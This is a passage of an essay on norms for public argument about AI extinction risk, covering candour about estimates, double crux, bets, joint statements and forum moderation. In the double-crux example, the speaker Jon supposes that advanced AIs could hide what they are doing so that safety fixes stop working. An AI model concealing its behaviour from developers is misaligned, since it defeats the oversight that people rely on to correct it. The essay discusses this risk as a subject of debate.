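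Someone who states an estimate of AI extinction risk in public doesn't have to make the opponent's case. But listeners who can't judge the arguments will treat the estimate as expert testimony, so they need to know whether other experts would give a similar one. In the same way, a surgeon who recommends an operation that most surgeons would refuse to perform should tell the patient that, even if she is sure she is right.

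The duty is strongest for advocates who appeal to authority. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. That is a fair question to ask someone who calls the danger a fantasy. But Hinton's estimate is 10–20%, which doesn't support an estimate of 95%, and a sceptic could ask an advocate who says 95% the same question. Sceptics who cite the superforecasters should likewise mention that the AI researchers' median is higher.

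These invented examples show how little candour need cost:

| What the speaker believes | A misleading statement | A candid one |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone | "Companies should manage their tail risks." | "I expect this to kill us if anyone builds it. Most researchers think the risk is much lower, and I can tell you why I disagree." |
| The risk is 25%, and a bad ban could raise it | "Stopping is naive." | "I wish nobody were building this, but I'm afraid of a badly designed ban." |
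| The risk is about 2% | "Serious people don't worry about this." | "It probably won't happen, but 2% is far too high to ignore. Some experts say much more." |

### Who owes the public an estimate

A private citizen can keep her estimate of extinction risk to herself, and so can a junior researcher who would lose her job by revealing it. They should avoid misleading people, but silence seldom does that. The head of an AI company should disclose his estimate, because he is exposing other people to the risk. Drug companies have to list serious side effects, even though the list frightens some patients, because patients are the ones who take the drug.

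Coxon's charge that executives sound calmer in public than in private is serious because, if it is true, the people who bear the risk are deciding how to vote, and whether to protest, with worse information than the people who create it. An executive can answer the charge by giving the public the same estimate he gives his colleagues, along with the event it refers to, the time span it covers and his reasons for it. Hubinger gave an event and a time span, and admitted that there was no plan. Amodei gave his 25% estimate without a time span or a clearly defined event.

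## Rules for arguing about the risk

Anyone who attacks Amodei's 25% has to guess what he meant by it. Several of the quarrels described so far began with a similarly unclear claim, and others began with a guess about somebody's motives. People in these arguments, and those who run the websites where they argue, have suggested rules for avoiding both problems. Five of these rules matter most for extinction estimates.

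### Name the event, the date and the conditions

In 2023 Evan Hubinger usually put existential risk from AI at about 80%, without a deadline. In 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. These estimates cover different events and time spans, so he could consistently believe both, and the lower number doesn't by itself show that he had become less worried.

In *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien (2017) treats clearing up this kind of confusion as the start of any useful argument. Sabien worked at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught workshops on reasoning. He advises people to define their terms, attach numbers, and talk about things anyone could observe. He counts it as success when a disagreement disappears at this stage, as often happens.

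A precise question can still leave out an outcome people care about, as the eight-week study's question left out a bloodless takeover. The rule may also push people who distrust probability estimates to invent one. But they can follow most of the rule without giving a number. Paul Christiano named an outcome and two conditions but no probability, and his statement is easier to argue with than a 25% estimate with no date.

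### Say what would change the number

Moderators of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, encourage writers to say what would change their minds. LessWrong's guide for new users describes the same habit as part of the site's culture. Neither site punishes people who don't do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their "normal technology" view will have failed if, within the next decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can.

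A little arithmetic can expose a careless answer. Suppose someone at 40% says that a certain test result, which she thinks is 80% likely, would raise her estimate to 45%. The opposite result must then lower it to 20%, because

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20% = 40%

If she says the opposite result would make no difference, she has contradicted herself.

People can also follow the rule but name evidence that would come too late to be useful. A sceptic might promise to reconsider once AI has killed a billion people, and a worried person might promise to relax once a superintelligence has behaved well for a century.

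### Criticise the argument before the motive

Sabien asks people to be sceptical of evidence that their opponent is malicious, because it is easy to convince oneself of that. Accusing someone of bad motives also doesn't show that their estimate is wrong, since extinction could be likely even if every warning from Anthropic were marketing.

The rule also requires critics to say when a summary is their own interpretation. Bensinger's sarcastic summaries in April would have done less damage with such a label. But people tend to drop these labels when they repeat a summary. A journalist changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030" within days, and "which in my view amounts to gambling with our lives" could easily become "he admits to gambling with our lives".

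Motives matter when someone asks to be trusted. If an AI company says that private tests show its model is safe, outsiders can't examine the argument, so they have to ask what the company gains from the claim. Academic journals deal with this through disclosure. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises them, asks peer reviewers to declare competing interests and to avoid hostile or derogatory personal remarks. An AI researcher who states an estimate could likewise disclose any shares in an AI company, so that critics don't have to hint at a hidden motive.

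### Judge belief and conduct separately

In 2023 the AI company Conjecture, whose leaders were campaigning about extinction risk, attacked responsible scaling policies, which are AI companies' promises to add safeguards as their systems become more capable. In these attacks it quoted Amodei's statements about the danger. Hubinger, who had earlier recommended funding for Conjecture, objected that quoting Amodei this way gave the heads of AI companies a reason to be vague about extinction. Others replied that company heads should tell the truth on a matter this important, whatever critics do with it.

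When an executive puts the risk of extinction at 25%, critics who want more candour would do better to attack the executive's policy than the admission. Otherwise that executive gets more abuse than one who privately believes the same and says nothing.

The two judgements can't be fully independent, because what people believed affects how we judge what they did. Someone who takes another passenger's suitcase by mistake is careless, not a thief. Similarly, a company head who sincerely puts the risk at 0.01% may be badly mistaken, but one who puts it at 25% and hides that estimate from the public is doing something worse. The rule is only to give two separate verdicts, as Shlegeris does on Amodei.

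### Hold high and low estimates to the same standard

Scott Alexander calls it an "isolated demand for rigour" when people hold a claim they dislike to a standard they apply to nothing else. Critics can check for this by applying the same standard to their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and rejects 60% because no tested model produces it should ask which tested model produces 0.1%. Critics who reject 0.1% because its holder hasn't answered every argument in Yudkowsky's book should ask whether they have themselves answered every argument for survival.

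The rule requires people with very high or very low estimates to give reasons and to allow for errors in them. It doesn't require treating all estimates as equally likely to be right, or starting everyone at 50%, which would be a mistake. One side's reasons may still turn out to be much better.

### Double crux, step by step

Most of Sabien's essay describes a method for finding out why two people disagree. A double crux is a question that matters so much to both people's views that either answer would move one of them a long way towards the other. Two invented people, Mara and Jon, might look for one as follows.

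1. They find a disagreement. Mara puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 2%, and Jon puts it at 40%.
2. They make it precise. They check that both are counting only extinction, and that neither is assuming an international ban.
3. They look for a double crux. Each first lists reasons alone, so as not to be swayed by the other. Mara expects developers to find dangerous behaviour in weaker AIs and fix it. Jon expects the fixes to stop working once AIs are clever enough to hide what they are doing. So both estimates depend on whether the fixes last.
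4. They test it in their imagination. If Mara notices that she would stay at 2% even if the fixes failed, because she thinks no AI could kill everyone, they have the wrong question.
5. They repeat the search. Nobody can observe yet whether fixes will work on a superintelligence, so they look for something nearer, such as whether the fixes made to today's AIs still work on the AIs of 2028.

Suppose Mara is 96% confident that the fixes will last, and Jon gives it only 25%. Their estimates could then break down like this:

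Mara: 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 38% = 2%

Jon: 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 52% = 40%

Suppose they also agree that the fixes would pass the 2028 test 95% of the time if the fixes are going to last, and 60% of the time if they aren't, since AIs may still be easy to fix in 2028 either way. Bayes' rule gives the last two rows.

| | Mara | Jon | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2% | 40% | 38 |
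| If they knew the fixes would last | 0.5% | 4% | 3.5 |
| If they knew the fixes would fail | 38% | 52% | 14 |
| If the fixes pass the 2028 test | 1.5% | 35% | 34 |
| If the fixes fail the 2028 test | 10% | 50% | 40 |

Knowing the answer to the crux would remove most of the disagreement, but the test Mara and Jon can run would hardly narrow it, and a failed test would widen it slightly. That fits the small effect of the best crux in the eight-week study. Still, a failed test would multiply Mara's estimate by five, which might change what she wants governments to do. She and Jon also now know they needn't keep arguing about whether a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone.

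Sabien admits that CFAR's instructions are weakest on how to find cruxes, and the later handbook version, also called *Double Crux*, describes the technique as "preliminary/tentative". Many people have no single crux. Sabien gives the example of someone with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. The method also works less well when people disagree about how to reason. If Mara trusts precedent and Jon trusts theory, every crux may lead back to that difference, which they would have no shared way to settle.

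### Opponents who write together

In an adversarial collaboration such as the eight-week study, opponents agree on the question and the method before they know the result, which makes it harder for the loser to say that the test was unfair.

A joint statement takes less work, because its authors only have to write down what they already agree on. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, has authors from two opposing camps. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, drafted the text after talking to all of them, and they rewrote it until each could accept it.

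They agreed on eleven points, several of which could be written into law. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and AIs should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, that whistleblowers need better protection, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly. A politician who can't judge between the two camps could adopt all of this without choosing a p(doom).

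The project began at a workshop in July 2025, where some of the authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They disagree about what happens later. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* camp, says the biggest disagreement is whether AI will start improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years. So asking each side what would change its mind may produce good answers that nobody can use until the danger, if it is real, is close.

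Opponents can also be wrong about what they agree on. All five expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, released a year after the statement, already make that forecast look too cautious.

Some members of the same circle now run experiments together. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRUX, a group of 17 researchers with differing expectations about AI who give AI agents long, messy real-world tasks. In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two mistakes, one of which needed a human to step in. This is a single result and almost no evidence about extinction, but people who have watched the same agent do the same task can at least argue about what it means instead of whether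 it happened. The group also plans to test whether AI can do AI research, which bears directly on the two camps' main disagreement.

### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Bets discourage exaggeration, but they don't work for extinction. If Jon bets Mara £1,000 that AI will kill everyone by 2035, he pays her if he is wrong and can't collect if he is right. He should refuse at any odds, even if he is certain he is right, so his refusal is not evidence that he is insincere.

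One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. If he values the money equally in either year, he gains on average only if he puts the chance of doom by then above

1 − 100/200 = 50%

This is really a loan, and critics sometimes ask why worried people don't borrow from a bank instead. Suppose someone borrows $10,000 for ten years at 5% interest above inflation. She will owe about $16,300 if the world survives, so on the same reasoning she gains only if the chance of extinction within ten years is above 39%. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's "over 10%" may have no reason to borrow. Even someone who puts the chance at 60% would have to spend the money before extinction to benefit from it, and would be in debt if the world survived.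 Banks also won't lend most people much without security, and borrowing with no intention of repaying if the world survives would be fraud.

A few people do make small adjustments. Kokotajlo has said that his family chose not to pay off its student loans, and that he bought a car with the longest loan he could get. Career choices are probably better evidence of sincerity. One participant in an online argument about such loans had taken a six-figure pay cut to work on AI risk.

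Bets on earlier events avoid the problem if a third party can check the result and both people will still be alive to see it. Christiano and Yudkowsky publicly bet their reputations, not money, on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected steadier progress, put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule the result should at least double the odds that his picture of AI progress is better than Christiano's. It should change anyone's p(doom) much less, because fast progress is only one part of Yudkowsky's argument.

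The sceptic Vasco Grilo has suggested betting on a doubling of global unemployment, or on the world's population falling below seven billion. Unemployment is the better subject, because more than a billion people would have to die for the population to fall that far, and the winner might then have trouble collecting.

### Whether to keep arguing with the same people

Slate Star Codex's *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016) recalls the village in *Fiddler on the Roof*, which is peaceful until someone mentions an old dispute over whether an animal was a horse or a mule. Everyone then starts shouting "Horse!" or "Mule!" again. Arguments about extinction risk can look much the same, with people repeating their percentages at each other.

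Nate Soares gave up on resolving his longest-running disagreements around 2017. In *hashing out long standing disagreements seems low value*, he estimates that he had spent about 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Paul Christiano, 40 with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson. All but Christiano worked at Open Philanthropy. Soares had tried plain argument, moderated discussion, slow letters and live written debate, and none of them noticeably sped up progress. If he and Christiano couldn't agree after all that, he saw little point in spending another hour with someone who knew less about his views.

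A commenter pointed out that machine learning engineers could use the same reasoning to ignore arguments for a high p(doom). To an outsider, AI safety is a field whose experts have disagreed about basic questions for years and will keep disagreeing whatever an engineer says. Soares has little basis for objecting if engineers spend their time elsewhere.

His total of roughly 205 hours is about five working weeks, which struck one reader as very little for such an important question. But the sceptics in the eight-week study barely changed their views despite long debate, so more hours of the same kind would probably not have helped much, though years might have. *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* describes a well-known debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, about whether AI would advance in a sudden leap, that never really resolved. The wider argument still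 progressed, partly because Christiano later reframed it in a way that helped people stop talking past each other. Karnofsky, who had doubted MIRI's approach to alignment, also changed his views over several years.

Soares objects to trying to convert a particular opponent, but he still recommends writing down one's views and occasionally debating people who reject them, because this reveals weak arguments and may persuade bystanders. Someone who argues about extinction risk in public should therefore write mainly for undecided readers rather than the opponent.

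### What moderators enforce and what votes reward

LessWrong and the EA Forum have hosted many of these arguments, and both have written norms. The table compares them with academic peer review, in which experts comment on a paper before a journal accepts it.

| | LessWrong | EA Forum | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the people in charge enforce | Quality of first posts, with a higher bar for newcomers writing about AI; limits on how often unpopular users may post; bans | Civility, honesty and staying on topic; bans for abusing votes | Confidentiality, declared interests, no personal attacks |
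| What they only encourage | Giving probabilities, admitting mistakes | Making predictions, explaining the true reasons for a belief | Specific criticism, backed by evidence |
| What earns rewards | Upvotes, which count for more from established users | Upvotes for helping readers, not for being agreeable | Little, since reviewers are usually anonymous |

Moderators mostly enforce good manners, because they can recognise an insult far more easily than an isolated demand for rigour. One worry in *Should LW have an official list of norms?* is that if moderators enforced more than manners, people would argue like lawyers about whether somebody had broken a rule, instead of about what is true. LessWrong's guide links to two lists of rules for good discussion and says that neither is official.

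Both sites let readers vote separately on whether a comment is valuable and whether they agree with it. On the EA Forum, agreement votes don't affect the writer's overall score, so a sceptic can in principle earn a good reputation among people who think he is wrong. Both sites defend this system with arguments rather than measurements. The evidence that votes influence later votes is better. In an experiment reported in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one early upvote, which raised the comments' final scores by 25% on average. A high score for a post about p(doom) may therefore depend partly on who happened to read it first.

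### Do polite norms protect insiders?

In 2025 Habryka banned one of LessWrong's best-known critics, Said Achmiz, for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka says he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. His main complaint was that Achmiz asked short questions implying that an author had been negligent, then dismissed the answers. Habryka guesses that answering a critical comment properly takes about five times as long as writing one, so one persistent critic can exhaust almost any author. He also thinks a few very active users decide the scores deep in a long thread, which can make an author feel the whole site is hostile.

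*Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, a rebuttal from May 2026, argues that honest authors should welcome probing questions, and that readers can vote down the bad ones. Authors could already ban Achmiz from their own posts, and eight had done so. The rebuttal also checks Habryka's claim that Achmiz had put many leading authors off the site. Some had complained, including Sabien, who once withheld a post because of him. But Habryka had also named Scott Alexander, who said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz, and Jacob Falkovich, who had written years earlier that his negative feeling about Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive". Habryka paraphrased this as having become "a lot better", which could also describe a feeling that was still negative.

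These errors show why people suspect that courtesy norms protect those in charge, since Achmiz had often criticised the moderators and Habryka had the final say. They don't settle whether the ban was right, because Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even without the complaints. Habryka considered appointing independent judges, but thought good ones would be hard to recruit and would care less about the outcome. He lets banned users publish a defence on the site.

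Insiders can also benefit even without a rule about tone. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin reported an experiment at a computer science conference where only some reviewers could see the authors' names. Those reviewers were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors. Hiding the names removes that advantage and takes very little effort.

LessWrong's higher bar for newcomers who write about AI could have a similar effect on extinction estimates. Its moderators want new users to know the existing arguments, which keeps out a lot of repetition. But many sceptics are newcomers, and they have less reason than worried people to read years of old posts before disagreeing. Moderators could therefore unintentionally turn away more sceptics than worried people. Outsiders can check this because LessWrong publicly displays rejected posts without usernames. They could mix rejected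 posts about AI risk with accepted ones by other newcomers, and ask both sceptical and worried readers to rate them without knowing which had been rejected.
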